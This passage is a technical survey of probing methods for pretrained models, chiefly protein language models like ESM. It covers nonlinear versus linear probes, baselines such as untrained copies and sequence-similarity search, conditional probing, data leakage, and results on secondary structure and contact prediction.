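In later work on disease-causing variants, Goodfire replaced mean pooling with covariance-based pooling, which records how features occur together. A covariance is built from products of coordinates, so even a linear head on the pooled result is a degree-2 probe of the original vectors.

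### Reading a property after its removal

Some researchers remove a property from a representation before they probe for something else. A nonlinear probe may then find traces of the removed property and lead them to the wrong conclusion.

Steier (2026), in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, studied models that predict the properties of molecules. Steier wanted to measure what the models' vectors contain about the arrangement of a molecule's atoms, beyond its composition. Steier described each molecule's composition by six numbers: the fractions of five elements and the total number of atoms. Steier then used linear regression to predict each coordinate of the model's vector from these numbers, and subtracted the prediction to get what is called the residual.

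To check the method, Steier probed the residuals for average atomic mass, which depends only on composition. Ridge regression could not predict atomic mass (R² of about −0.003). Gradient-boosted trees, which sum the outputs of many small decision trees, had an R² between 0.68 and 0.95 on the six models in this test. Steier's explanation is that the subtraction removes only the linear part of the composition and leaves nonlinear functions of it in the residuals.

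Suppose molecules contain 0, 1 or 3 oxygen atoms, equally often, and one coordinate of the vector is the square of this number.

| Oxygen atoms | Coordinate | Linear prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.86 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.29 | −1.29 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.57 | 0.43 |

The residual is uncorrelated with the number of oxygen atoms, so a linear probe can't predict the number from it. But each number of atoms gives a different residual, so a decision tree with two cuts can recover the number exactly.

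Steier recommends linear probes for residuals. They avoid this error, but the score of zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the element fractions, and the subtraction removed every linear link to those fractions, so ridge regression had to score about zero however much information about composition remained. Even a linear probe could predict another property partly from that remaining information if the property depends nonlinearly on composition.

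Steier's other check does not have this weakness. It compares isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, could use composition to tell them apart. For 38,784 pairs of isomers, a linear classifier predicted which molecule had the larger gap between two of its electronic energy levels. It was right 94.6% of the time when given the residuals of the best model, PaiNN, but only 52.5% of the time, close to chance, when given the part of the vector that the regression had predicted from composition.

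### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose an MLP probe on ESM-2 vectors predicts secondary structure several points better than a linear probe, and both were trained with enough data and well-chosen regularization penalties. A few more experiments could show where the difference comes from.

A researcher could adapt Nanda's test with one player's moves by training a separate linear probe for each of the 20 amino acids, so that the amino acid is fixed within each probe. If these probes together match the MLP, the MLP's advantage probably comes from combining the amino acid with other information in the vector. The separate probes have 20 times as many weights in total as a single linear probe, so a fair comparison needs a large dataset like that of Joeres and colleagues.

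The size of the smallest nonlinear probe that closes the gap also suggests how much computation the probe is adding. If a rank-1 probe matches the MLP, the label is only one multiplication away from what a linear probe can read. If closing the gap takes hundreds of hidden units, the probe may be computing much more of the label itself, and comparing against shuffled labels at each width would help rule out memorisation.

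A linear probe can also fail because the labels were poorly chosen. DSSP assigns eight types of structure, which researchers usually merge into helix, strand and neither. A linear probe gives each class a single convex region, so it may fail when a merged class covers several separate groups of vectors. To test for this, the researcher could train a linear probe on the eight original types and merge its predictions afterwards. If it then matches the MLP, the merging caused the gap.

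Comparing scores across layers can show whether the model makes the property easier to read in later layers. In Othello-GPT, Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe's accuracy on colour stayed near 75% from the second layer they probed to the last, while its accuracy on "mine" and "yours" rose to over 99%. This suggests that the network worked out whether each disc was "mine" or "yours" and never converted the answer into colours. If the linear probe on ESM-2 catches up with the MLP in later layers, the model itself has probably done the computation that the MLP did at earlier layers.

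None of these tests can identify a model that stores two values separately but uses only their product. A researcher would have to change the stored values inside the model to do that. In the example of the two signs, reversing either a or b changes the product, but reversing both does not. If the model's output depends only on the product, reversing both should therefore have no effect on the output. If the output changes, the model also uses a or b in some other way.

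## What must a probe beat before pretraining gets the credit?

A linear probe on ESM-2 vectors can predict secondary structure well even if pretraining contributed little to the score. Some amino acids favour helices, an architecture can make a property easier to read even with random weights, and a test protein may have a close relative in the training set. Researchers test these explanations with baselines that remove pretraining, or the link between vectors and labels, while each keeps one other possible source of a good score.

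### What each baseline rules out

| Baseline | What it uses | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The same vectors, with the labels in random order | Chance, including luck in choosing a layer or setting |
| One-hot encoding | The raw letters | The probe learned the task from the sequence |
| Letter or fragment frequencies | Counts of single letters or short fragments | Composition |
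| Neighbouring letters | One-hot encodings of a window around the position | Local context |
| Untrained copy | Vectors from the same architecture with random weights | Architecture and random features |
| Similarity search | The label of the most similar training sequence | Copying from relatives |

Shuffled labels test for selection effects only if the researcher repeats the whole search over layers and settings after each shuffle. A low score on one-hot input shows only that this head could not learn the task from raw letters with these labels. A head better suited to one-hot input might learn it.

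Simple baselines can score high. In *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026), probes on ESM embeddings separated viral from cellular proteins with an AUC of 0.967 to 0.997. The best baseline using only protein length, amino-acid frequencies or two-letter fragment frequencies reached 0.883. Guessing gives 0.5, so this baseline achieved more than three quarters of the probes' gain over guessing.

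The untrained copy is often hard to beat, and it isolates the effect of pretraining most directly of the six baselines because it keeps the same architecture, input, pooling and head.

### Why an untrained network can be a good feature extractor

No linear probe can read the product of the previous section's two signs, a and b, from the signs themselves, but a layer of random units can make it readable. Each unit computes max(0, ua + vb + c) with its own random u, v and c. With enough units, the four possible inputs almost certainly become four linearly independent vectors, so a linear probe can fit any labelling of them. The layer computes many nonlinear functions of a and b without having learned anything about products, and training the probe finds a combination that works.

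An untrained recurrent network or transformer also mixes information between positions. Its vector at each position depends on the surrounding letters, so a probe can use context that a one-hot encoding of a single letter lacks.

An untrained network also tends to give similar inputs similar vectors. *Diffusion Sequence Models for Enhanced Protein Representation and Generation* therefore uses an ESM-2 with random weights as a benchmark for how much a probe can gain from sequence similarity alone. How well random weights work depends on the architecture. *ProtModernBERT* (2026) found that an untrained ProtBert did little better than chance on secondary structure, while an untrained ESM-2 did substantially better.

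### An early test on text

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compares recurrent networks of similar size, trained on several tasks, with untrained ones. The untrained baseline follows reservoir computing, in which researchers fix a random network and train only the classifier that reads it. The probe, an MLP with 1,000 hidden units, predicted parts of speech and "supertags", 1,327 labels that describe how a word combines with the words around it.

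The table shows percentage accuracy for the better layer of a language model trained on 63 million sentences and for the first layer of an untrained network. The "usual tag" rule assigns each word its most frequent label in the probe's training data.

| Task | Share of labels | Trained | Untrained | Usual tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 100% | 96.9 | 93.7 | 89.9 |
| Part of speech | 10% | 96.1 | 90.5 | 88.6 |
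| Part of speech | 1% | 94.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 |
| Supertags | 100% | 93.1 | 85.4 | 71.6 |
| Supertags | 10% | 90.1 | 77.0 | 68.3 |
| Supertags | 1% | 83.9 | 60.9 | 62.3 |

When the probe was trained on all the labels, the untrained network came within about 3 points of the trained one on parts of speech and 8 points on supertags. It also beat every network that Zhang and Bowman had trained to reproduce its input sentence. When the probe had only 1% of the labels, the untrained network did worse than the rule that gives each word its most common tag.

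Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was identifying the neighbouring words from each vector and memorising which tags went with which combinations. Such memorisation takes many labelled examples. To check this, they trained probes to predict nearby words, and probes on the untrained networks did better than those on any trained network. Because the trained networks' vectors were still better for predicting tags, Zhang and Bowman conclude that these networks capture syntax as well as word identity.

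The untrained networks' first layer also beat their second on parts of speech, by about 3 points. Researchers have found that layers ranked the same way in ELMo and in translation models. A difference between layers can therefore come from the architecture, so the untrained copy's scores are worth plotting beside the pretrained model's.

### Brain recordings and time series

Two studies from October 2026 found that pretraining added less than one might expect. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) tested five public models of electrical recordings from the brain (EEG) and one of their own. They fitted logistic regression to each model and to an untrained copy, using validation data to choose the layer. Their simple baseline was band power, the strength of the signal in five frequency ranges at each electrode, which serves much the same purpose as amino-acid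 frequencies do for proteins.

The next table gives balanced accuracy for classifying five sleep stages. Band power scored between 0.511 and 0.520, depending on how each model's input was prepared.

| Model | Pretrained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| CBraMod | 0.596 | 0.461 |
| LUNA | 0.568 | 0.593 |
| LuMamba | 0.565 | 0.601 |
| EEGPT | 0.552 | 0.584 |
| LaBraM | 0.527 | 0.479 |
| Jeon and colleagues' model | 0.366 | 0.360 |

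Five pretrained models beat band power, but three of them did worse than untrained versions of the same models (last column). Beating band power alone therefore does not show that pretraining helped.

On a task with eight emotions, band power beat all six pretrained models. It scored 0.177 to 0.190 on macro-F1, which weights all classes equally, while the best pretrained model scored 0.168. When Jeon and colleagues retrained the band-power probe 500 times on shuffled labels, it averaged about 0.12 and never matched its score with real labels. The recordings therefore contained information about emotion, but the probes recovered it less well from the models' vectors.

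The comparison may be somewhat unfair to pretraining. For example, all the recordings were cut to five seconds, while CBraMod was pretrained on 30-second ones, and that mismatch probably affects random weights less. Reducing the labels to 10% didn't reveal an advantage for pretraining like the one Zhang and Bowman found. The gap between pretrained and untrained models grew by more than 0.02 in only five of 18 cases, and in three of those the untrained model was ahead.

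An untrained copy's score also depends on its random weights. When Jeon and colleagues drew the random weights twice for the same model and task, the two scores differed by 0.030 on average and by 0.115 at most. A pretrained model's lead of 0.02 over a single untrained copy is therefore weak evidence that pretraining helped.

*Random Initialization as a Baseline for Time Series Foundation Models* (Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim, 2026) compares seven pretrained models with untrained copies, using five random initializations of each. It tests them on classifying recordings with several channels, using four kinds of probe and 26 or 27 datasets per model. Pretraining raised every model's mean accuracy, by 1.43 to 5.19 percentage points, with an average of 2.58. Across 183 pairs of a model and a dataset, the pretrained version did better in 127 and worse in 53. After correction for multiple tests, the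 advantage was statistically significant only for NuTime, but Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim warn that this does not show the other models to be equivalent to their untrained copies.

The random draws hardly mattered here, with a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point, largely because the results were averaged over many datasets. If two draws typically differ by 3 points on one dataset, their averages over 26 independent datasets would differ by only about 0.6 points. A study of one protein property has no such averaging, so it needs several untrained copies.

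The choice of probe changed how much pretraining seemed to add. Switching from linear to nonlinear probes reduced the gain from 2.59 points to 0.93 for MOMENT-Large but raised it from 1.15 to 3.97 for Mantis. Sungu Isiacik and Ifrim suggest that random features explain part of the untrained networks' success. They point to ROCKET, which applies random filters to a time series and trains only a classifier on the results. ROCKET averaged 75.4% on the 24 datasets that all methods shared, against 73.1% for Mantis, the best pretrained model. The two scores are not fully comparable, because ROCKET's comes from its own classifier and Mantis's is an average over four probes.

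### Neighbouring words and neighbouring residues

Even when a probe does clearly better on a pretrained model than on an untrained copy, the difference doesn't show what pretraining added. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, propose a "context-only hypothesis" that a probe learns its task only from the identities of the neighbouring words. They trained small MLP probes to recover those words from a single BERT vector, with 8,282 possible answers. At the best layer for each position, the probes identified the next word 62.3% of the time, the previous word 51.2%, words two steps away 24.2% and words three steps away 14.7%. At the layer that represents words without context, their accuracy was between 6% and 12%.

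Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that beating an untrained copy does not refute the hypothesis that probes rely on context, because the pretrained model may simply store the same context in a better form. Zhang and Bowman's result is open to this objection. A trained network might lose a neighbouring word's exact identity but keep what kind of word it was, which is often enough to predict a tag. The objection applies to the claim that a model represents syntax as such, but not to the more modest claim that pretraining made the labels easier to predict.

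Kunz and Kuhlmann also tested whether limiting the training data helps. With up to about 1,000 examples, probes for dependency labels did better on BERT's context-free layer than on its sixth layer, and the sixth layer did better only with larger training sets. They think the probes first learn simple cues, such as the word "the", which are clearer in the context-free layer. So with few labels, pretraining can seem to help much more when the baseline is an untrained network than when it is plain word vectors.

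The length of the baseline's vectors also matters. ELMo's context-free vectors have 512 coordinates, half as many as its later layers. When Kunz and Kuhlmann joined each of these vectors to a copy of itself, which adds no information, probes trained on the doubled vectors overtook those trained on ELMo's first contextual layer for training sets of up to 2,048 examples. With every coordinate duplicated, the same change to each weight changes the output twice as much, which probably made the probe learn faster.

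The same argument applies to proteins, where a vector should be able to store neighbours more easily because there are only 20 common amino acids. Listing the 14 neighbours in a window of 15 residues takes about 60 bits, and an ESM-2 vector has 1,280 coordinates. A suitable baseline would give the probe one-hot encodings of the whole window, for a total of 300 inputs. To choose the window's width, a researcher could train probes on the ESM-2 vector to predict the amino acid at each distance along the sequence, and find where they stop doing better than guesses based on overall amino acid frequencies.

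The baseline should include both a linear probe and an MLP, because an MLP can capture combinations of residues, such as the water-repelling residues that recur every three or four positions in many helices. If a linear probe on ESM-2 still outscores both baseline probes, the identities of the residues in that window cannot explain its score. This is a realistic test for secondary structure, since Crooks and Brenner's estimate implies that local sequence leaves most of the structure undetermined.

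### What the representation adds to the baseline

Subtracting a baseline's score can hide what a representation contributes. Suppose a label combines two facts about a residue, whether it is buried inside the protein and whether it is in a helix, and all four combinations are equally common. If the baseline reveals only the first fact and the representation only the second, each provides 1 bit of information about the label. The difference is 0, even though the representation contains information about the label that the baseline lacks.

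*Conditional probing* solves this by giving the baseline B to both probes. With φ for the representation, the measure is

Perf([B; φ]) − Perf([B; 0]),

where Perf is a probe's performance, the brackets join two vectors, and 0 is a vector of zeros that stands in for the missing representation. In the example, the first probe has 2 bits of information and the second has 1, so the representation adds 1 bit.

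The paper used conditional probing to revisit the two ELMo layers that Hewitt and Liang had compared. With linear probes and ELMo's context-free vectors as the baseline, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer was still ahead, but half of its lead under subtraction had come from information that the word alone provides. In RoBERTa, this word-level information about parts of speech became harder to extract in later layers, while the rest remained accessible.

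In conditional probing, a gain can be attributed to pretraining only if the baseline B contains everything the probe could have used without pretraining. For ESM-2, B could combine a one-hot window with the vector from an untrained copy of the model. With 300 proteins, however, the probe that receives φ can overfit to its many extra dimensions, while the probe that receives zeros in place of φ cannot, so the measured gain can be too low or even negative.

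Another measure asks how far frozen vectors go towards the performance of a fully trained model. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, define

normalised score = (frozen − random) / (full − random),

where "frozen" is the score with pretrained weights held fixed, "random" is the score with untrained weights held fixed, and "full" is the score after fine-tuning the whole pretrained model. Their task was to find the words in a sentence that answer a question such as "Who took a walk?". Their smallest model scored 36.4 frozen, 24.2 random and 44.6 after full fine-tuning, so its normalised score is 12.2 / 20.4, or 0.60. Their largest scored 44.7, 26.1 and 65.8, which gives 18.6 / 39.7, or 0.47.

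Pretraining added more points to the larger model's score, but its normalised score was lower because fine-tuning helped it even more. The three raw scores should therefore appear beside the ratio. Griffiths and Musolesi also trained the token embeddings along with the probe in both the frozen and the random condition, so the "frozen" models were not entirely frozen. In stricter tests without that training, they still found some information about the answers in the pretrained layers.

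The normalised score is misleading when fine-tuning does worse than the untrained baseline. On an Alzheimer's dataset, Jeon and colleagues report 0.991 for a probe on frozen pretrained LUNA, 0.951 for a probe on the same model untrained, and about 0.66 for the pretrained model after fine-tuning. The normalised score would be about −0.14, even though the probe on the pretrained model beat the untrained baseline.

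### Relatives in the test set

With a random split, a probe can score well just by recognising protein families. If a family has five members and each protein has a 20% chance of going into the test set, a test protein from that family has a 99.8% chance of having at least one relative in the training set. The untrained copy benefits too, because it gives relatives similar vectors. A random split can therefore raise both scores and hide a real advantage of pretraining, much as repeated words did in the text datasets that Ray Choudhury and Kalra filtered.

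A similarity search measures this directly. For each test protein, it finds the most similar training sequence and copies its label. A probe that does no better has not shown that its vectors are useful for anything beyond finding relatives. *QMAP*, a benchmark for short proteins called peptides, also reports how close the nearest relative is:

max_id(i) = max_j Id(i, j),

where Id(i, j) is the share of matching letters after aligning test sequence i with training sequence j. Plotting a probe's accuracy against this number shows whether it works only on proteins with close relatives.

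To prevent this, researchers keep similar sequences on the same side of the split. *Learning protein representations with conformational dynamics*, for example, allows no more than 30% identity between sets. Chains of similarity make this difficult. Suppose sequence B is 40% identical to both A and C, but A and C are only 20% identical to each other. A and C can go into different sets only if the researcher discards B. GraphPart, the method that *QMAP* builds on, represents sequences as points in a graph, links every pair above the threshold, and divides the graph. *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL* proves that finding the best split is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently, so its software clusters the sequences and then finds an approximate solution.

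The validation set should also exclude relatives of the training sequences, because they can favour settings that help a model memorise families. *SpanSeq* repeated the development of two published models and found that random splits affected development as well as the final test.

A strict sequence split can still leave shortcuts. Rochereau, AlQuraishi and colleagues, in *Structure-based and leakage-free data splits for rigorous protein function evaluation*, point out that proteins with dissimilar sequences may have similar structures and functions. Species can also be a shortcut. *Protein Language Models are Accidental Taxonomists* examined datasets that contrast pairs of interacting proteins with random pairs. The two proteins in an interacting pair almost always came from the same species, so a probe could do well by checking whether the species matched.

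### When pretraining has seen the test proteins

Splitting the labelled data does not remove test proteins from the pretraining data. *Greater than the Sum of Its Parts* (2025) reports that researchers generally treat test data and pretraining data as separate, presumably because pretraining uses no labels. But a model that has seen a protein or its relatives may have learned patterns specific to that family, which could make its vectors more useful for that family than for an unfamiliar protein.

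Estimates of the effect of leakage vary. In *Beware of Data Leakage from Protein LLM Pretraining*, Hermann, Fiedler and colleagues (2024) predicted the temperature at which proteins unfold, using both an ordinary similarity split and one that also kept test proteins dissimilar from the pretraining data. They found that the ordinary split distorted measured performance by 11.1% on average. Szymborski and Emad, in *A flaw in using pre-trained pLLMs in protein-protein interaction inference models*, confirmed leakage from pretraining in predictions of which proteins interact. *UDSMProt* found only a small effect in a related case, where a classifier used statistics about each protein's relatives from a database containing the test sequences.

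The most direct evidence comes from *Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models*, which varied how much the pretraining data overlapped with the test set while keeping the architecture, amount of compute and later training fixed. More overlap substantially improved the detection of known protein domains (recurring functional units) in the test set but barely changed performance on a separate validation set, so the models had improved on the proteins they had seen but not in general.

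Whether this counts as leakage depends on what the score is for. *TMbed*, which presents a method for finding membrane proteins, defends the usual practice on the grounds that pretraining typically covers nearly all known sequences, including hundreds of millions of membrane proteins that nobody has studied in the laboratory, so a test protein resembles the ones users will ask about. That is a good defence for a tool that annotates known sequences, but not for claims about newly designed proteins or general rules of folding.

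The pretrained model's lead over an untrained copy reflects both general knowledge of proteins and familiarity with the test families, because the untrained copy has seen no proteins at all. Separating the two requires pretraining again without those families, or testing on proteins that have no relatives in the pretraining data. The second option can be difficult for large models, since *Artificial Intelligence for Therapeutic Peptide Discovery and Development* notes that the exact contents of their pretraining data can be hard to reconstruct.

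## What have probes found in protein language models?

Probes of protein language models have worked best on structure. Pretraining makes secondary structure and contacts between residues much easier to predict, and larger models usually do better. Results are more mixed for properties such as binding strength, where an early layer often does as well as a late one and a model with random weights sometimes does as well as a pretrained one.

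### TAPE and the first ESM models

Rao, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) built an early shared benchmark for these models in *Evaluating Protein Transfer Learning with TAPE*. Its five tasks cover secondary structure, contacts, fluorescence, stability and remote homology. The remote homology task is to assign a protein to one of 1,195 folds, or overall shapes, when the training set contains only distant relatives. The baselines were one-hot encodings, networks without pretraining, and features from alignments, which line up a protein with its known relatives to show how each position has varied in evolution.

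TAPE fine-tuned its models instead of freezing them, so its scores show whether pretraining gives a useful starting point, not what the pretrained vectors encode in any of the four senses from the first section.

The head for secondary structure was also powerful. It had two convolutions, with windows of 129 and 257 residues, followed by two recurrent layers. With one-hot input, it correctly predicted the structure of 69% of the residues in CB513, a test set of 513 proteins that share at most 25% of their sequence with any training protein. The three networks pretrained only to predict amino acids reached 73% to 75%, and alignment features reached 80%.

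Pretraining helped more with remote homology. The table gives percentage accuracy on three test sets. The LSTM is a recurrent network, and both versions learned from the same fold labels.

| Input | Distant relatives (same fold) | Closer (same superfamily) | Closest (same family) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 9 | 8 | 39 |
| Alignment | 9 | 9 | 53 |
| LSTM, not pretrained | 12 | 13 | 68 |
| LSTM, pretrained | 26 | 43 | 92 |

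The family test alone would have made all the methods look much better at recognising folds than they were.

Rives and colleagues trained the first ESM models on 250 million protein sequences. According to the review *Generative models for protein sequence modeling*, they tested the models' representations on remote homology, secondary structure and contacts. They recovered contacts by training linear projections of the model's vectors on known structures, which supports the claim that contacts are accessible to linear projections. The result doesn't establish how much the recovery depended on what the projections learned in training, but a later study of contacts answered that question more clearly.

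### Contacts from attention maps

Biologists could already predict contacts without a language model. When two residues touch, a mutation in one often makes a matching mutation in the other more likely to survive, so the two positions vary together across related proteins. The program Gremlin fits a statistical model to an alignment of one protein family, with a coupling for every pair of positions, and predicts contacts between the pairs with the strongest couplings.

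In *Transformer Protein Language Models Are Unsupervised Structure Learners*, Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020) looked for the same information in ESM-1b, a 650-million-parameter model with 33 layers of 20 attention heads each. For each protein, every head produces a map whose entry (i, j) is the weight the head gives to residue j when it updates residue i. Each ordered pair of residues therefore has 660 weights, one from each head.

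They first made each map symmetric, since contacts have no direction. They then applied a standard correction,

F′_ij = F_ij − F_i F_j / F,

where F_i and F_j are the sums of row i and column j, and F is the sum of the whole map. This removes the part of an entry that arises because residue i or j has high values with every other residue. The corrected entries a_1,ij to a_660,ij went into a logistic regression:

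p(contact) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − Σ_k β_k a_k,ij)).

Training adjusted only the probe's 661 parameters. It used 20 proteins, with another 20 for choosing the settings and the remaining 14,842 for testing. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights set many of them to zero, and 102 of the 660 attention heads proved useful.

The next table gives long-range precision. For a protein with L residues, this is the percentage of the L highest-scoring pairs that are true contacts, counting only pairs of residues at least 24 positions apart in the sequence. PSICOV and mfDCA are other programs that work from alignments.

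| Method | Precision |
|---|---|
| ESM-1b, 20 training proteins | 41.1 |
| ESM-1b, one training protein | 39.2 |
| ESM-1b, labels from Gremlin instead of structures | 39.9 |
| ESM-1b, average of the 10 best heads | 38.5 |
| ESM-1b, best single head | 29.3 |
| ESM-1 with 34 layers, 20 training proteins | 34.7 |
| TAPE's transformer, 20 training proteins | 11.2 |
| Gremlin, large alignments | 39.3 |
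| Gremlin, alignments from ESM-1b's training data | 31.3 |
| mfDCA, large alignments | 33.0 |
| PSICOV, large alignments | 32.6 |

When both learned from the same sequences, ESM-1b scored almost 10 points higher than Gremlin. With larger alignments, Gremlin scored nearly as well as ESM-1b, which did better on only 55% of the test proteins.

Some of the probe's false positives may be real contacts. Most were within a few positions of a true contact. In one protein where they were farther away, the predicted pairs matched contacts between two bound copies of the protein, which the labels omit because they cover only a single copy.

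### Why the probe gets little of the credit

Twenty proteins supply enough labels to fit the probe's 661 parameters, since a single protein of 250 residues has about 30,000 pairs at least six positions apart. But the probe can learn little about folding from these labels, because it doesn't receive the amino acids as input and applies the same weights to every pair in every protein. Which residues touch in a new protein depends on how that protein folds, and a weighted sum fitted to 20 examples cannot capture how thousands of other families fold. The information about each new protein must therefore come from the attention maps, with the labels used to set how much weight each map gets.

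The variants in the table support this. Averaging ten heads with equal weights lowered precision by less than 3 points, even though this used the labels only to pick the heads. Replacing the known structures with Gremlin's predictions on 20 alignments lowered it by just over 1 point, so the probe could be trained without structural labels. One training protein was nearly enough, but the result depended on which one. Over 100 repetitions with a single protein, precision averaged 35.6 with a standard deviation of 8.9, compared with a standard deviation of 0.3 for 20 proteins.

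Rao, Meier and colleagues also tried the head that Rives and colleagues had used, which scores a pair of residues from their final-layer vectors:

score = (x_i W₁)·(x_j W₂) + b.

The probe's projections from 1,280 to 512 dimensions give it about 1.3 million parameters. It was compared with the logistic regression on 15 difficult proteins from CASP13, a structure-prediction contest.

| Probe of ESM-1b | Training proteins | Long-range precision |
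|---|---|---|
| Bilinear, final-layer vectors | 20 | 11.2 |
| Bilinear, final-layer vectors | 14,257 | 20.1 |
| Logistic regression, attention maps | 20 | 18.6 |

The bilinear probe was the most accurate, gaining 1.5 points from about 700 times as many proteins. But its score is much weaker evidence about the model, because the probe could have learned a good deal about contacts from so many structures. Like the bilinear probe, an attention head compares two residues by multiplying projections of their vectors. ESM-1b had learned these projections during pretraining, whereas the bilinear probe had to learn its own from the labels.

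The result therefore shows that a probe with very little capacity can recover contacts from the model, and there is good evidence that pretraining made this possible. During pretraining, the probe's precision rose linearly as the model got better at predicting hidden amino acids. The architecture and the form of the probe stayed the same, so neither can explain the rise.

It is less clear what the model learned about folding in general. Precision tended to be higher for proteins with more known relatives, which are also more common in the pretraining data. On the 15 contest proteins, ESM-1b (18.6) and Gremlin (16.8) both scored less than half what they did on the main test set. According to *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Zhang and colleagues later concluded that protein models predict structure mainly by memorising and retrieving patterns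 of residues that evolve together. A model that works this way still encodes contacts in the sense of making them accessible, but it may do badly on a protein unlike those in its training data.

The attention maps also contain information about secondary structure. For each residue, Rao, Meier and colleagues gave a logistic regression the 660 attention entries linking that residue to each position from five before it to five after it, or 7,260 inputs in total. Trained on 100 proteins, the regression reached 79.3% accuracy on CB513, higher than any pretrained network in TAPE, whose training set had 8,678 proteins.

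### Binding sites, or cysteine?

Vig and colleagues first studied attention in five protein models without training a probe. For each head, they calculated the share of attention weights above 0.3 that linked residues in contact. Only 1.3% of all residue pairs are in contact, but the share for the best head in each model ranged from 44.5% to 63.2%. Because this calculation fits no parameters, the contact labels could raise the share only through the choice of head, and the result remained significant after correcting for the number of heads.

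Binding sites, where a protein attaches to other molecules, make up 4.8% of residues. In TapeBert, the transformer from TAPE, head 6 of layer 11 directed 49% of its strong attention to them. The same head directed 64% to residues that cells modify chemically after making the protein, although these make up only 0.8% of residues.

This head may simply be recognising cysteine. Another of the paper's tables shows that the head directs 83.2% of its attention to this amino acid, which makes up only 1.3% of residues. Cysteines often bind metals, and pairs of them often form chemical bonds that hold a protein together, so a head that only recognised cysteine could score well on both binding sites and modifications. Ruling this out would require comparing the head's 49% and 64% with the shares of all cysteines that carry each annotation.

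Vig and colleagues' controls do not address this. They shuffled each residue's attention weights among the other positions, which tests whether the match could be due to chance but also destroys any preference for an amino acid. They also tried a model with random weights, but none of its attention exceeded 0.3, so there was nothing to count. Across all heads, amino acids that often replace one another in evolution received similar patterns of attention (a correlation of 0.73 with a standard substitution table). This suggests that the heads respond to shared chemical properties as well as to particular amino acids, but it does not show what any one head detects.

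Vig and colleagues trained linear probes on TapeBert and found that secondary structure could be read from its lower layers, while binding sites and contacts became easier to read in deeper ones. Information about contacts built up gradually across the layers in the residue vectors, but when they probed the attention weights, they found most of it in the last one or two of the 12 layers. The contact probe for vectors took the differences and products of two residues' coordinates as input, so it was linear in those combinations but not in the coordinates themselves. The probes' scores are evidence that this information is accessible in the model. Vig and colleagues call their analysis "purely associative" and do not conclude that the model relies on binding sites or contacts.

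### Which properties gain from pretraining?

In *Feature Reuse and Scaling*, Li, Amini and colleagues (2024) ran 370 experiments to find out what pretraining contributes to different tasks. They attached linear heads to every layer of two families of frozen models, the ESM transformers and the convolutional CARP models. They compared these with one-hot encodings and two kinds of untrained copy. One kind had random weights, and the other had the pretrained weights in shuffled positions, which keeps their typical size but destroys what the model learned.

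The table shows final-layer results for the ESM family. Both untrained copies are of ESM-1b, which has 650 million parameters. The first two rows give accuracy, and the others give the rank correlation between predicted and measured values. GB1 is a small binding domain whose mutants differ in how strongly they bind, and AAV is a virus whose mutants differ in viability.

| Task | One-hot | Random weights | Shuffled weights | Pretrained, 43M | Pretrained, 650M |
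|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary structure (CB513) | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| Location in the cell | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Melting temperature | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| AAV, from one or two mutations to more | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| GB1, random split | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| GB1, from weak binders to strong ones | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
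| AAV, from one mutation to more | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| GB1, from one or two mutations to more | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Pretraining most clearly improved the prediction of secondary structure. TAPE used the same training proteins and test set, so comparing the two studies shows how much the head matters. On one-hot input, the linear head scored 49% and TAPE's large head scored 69%. The 20-point difference must come from the head, since only the large head could combine neighbouring residues. A linear head on frozen ESM-1b reached 82%, which is higher than the large head scored on one-hot input or with alignments (80%). This strongly supports the claim that pretraining made secondary structure accessible, because a far more powerful head did worse when given the sequence itself.

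For the next five tasks in the table, the pretrained model also outperformed both untrained copies. The random-split GB1 result is the least impressive of these, since one-hot encodings already reached 0.79. The melting-temperature result could partly reflect differences between species. The data come from 13 species and the split does not hold any of them out, so a probe could use information about a protein's species to predict the melting temperature typical of that species.

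The last two tasks do not support any claim about pretraining. On AAV with single mutants for training, ESM-1b beat one-hot encodings by 0.19, but its lead over the random copies was not statistically significant. A comparison with one-hot encodings alone would have suggested that pretraining helped. On the hardest GB1 split, which has 381 training sequences, ESM-1b only matched the one-hot encoding. Li and colleagues suspect that this task is too difficult for any pretrained model with so little data.

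### Larger models and later layers

Li and colleagues reasoned that if a task depends on what a model learns in pretraining, scores should rise with model size, layer depth, and pretraining time. For depth and pretraining time, they counted a trend only if the rank correlation with the score exceeded 0.9. Only secondary structure prediction met all the conditions. The correlation between its scores and depth was about 0.95 in ESM-1b and 0.99 in the largest CARP model.

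On the other tasks where pretraining helped, most of the gain came within the first three to five layers, and scores then levelled off. Scores for melting temperature correlated negatively with depth in ESM-1b (−0.43). Li and colleagues conclude that these tasks rely on simple features that a model learns early in pretraining, and that larger models of the same kind may not do better on them.

The cut-off of 0.9, which the paper acknowledges is arbitrary, affects how some tasks are classified. Scores for location in the cell had a correlation of 0.83 with progress in pretraining, so they rose fairly steadily, but the task is classified as not improving. A task that uses complex features from the middle of a network would also miss the cut-off if its score fell again in the last layers.

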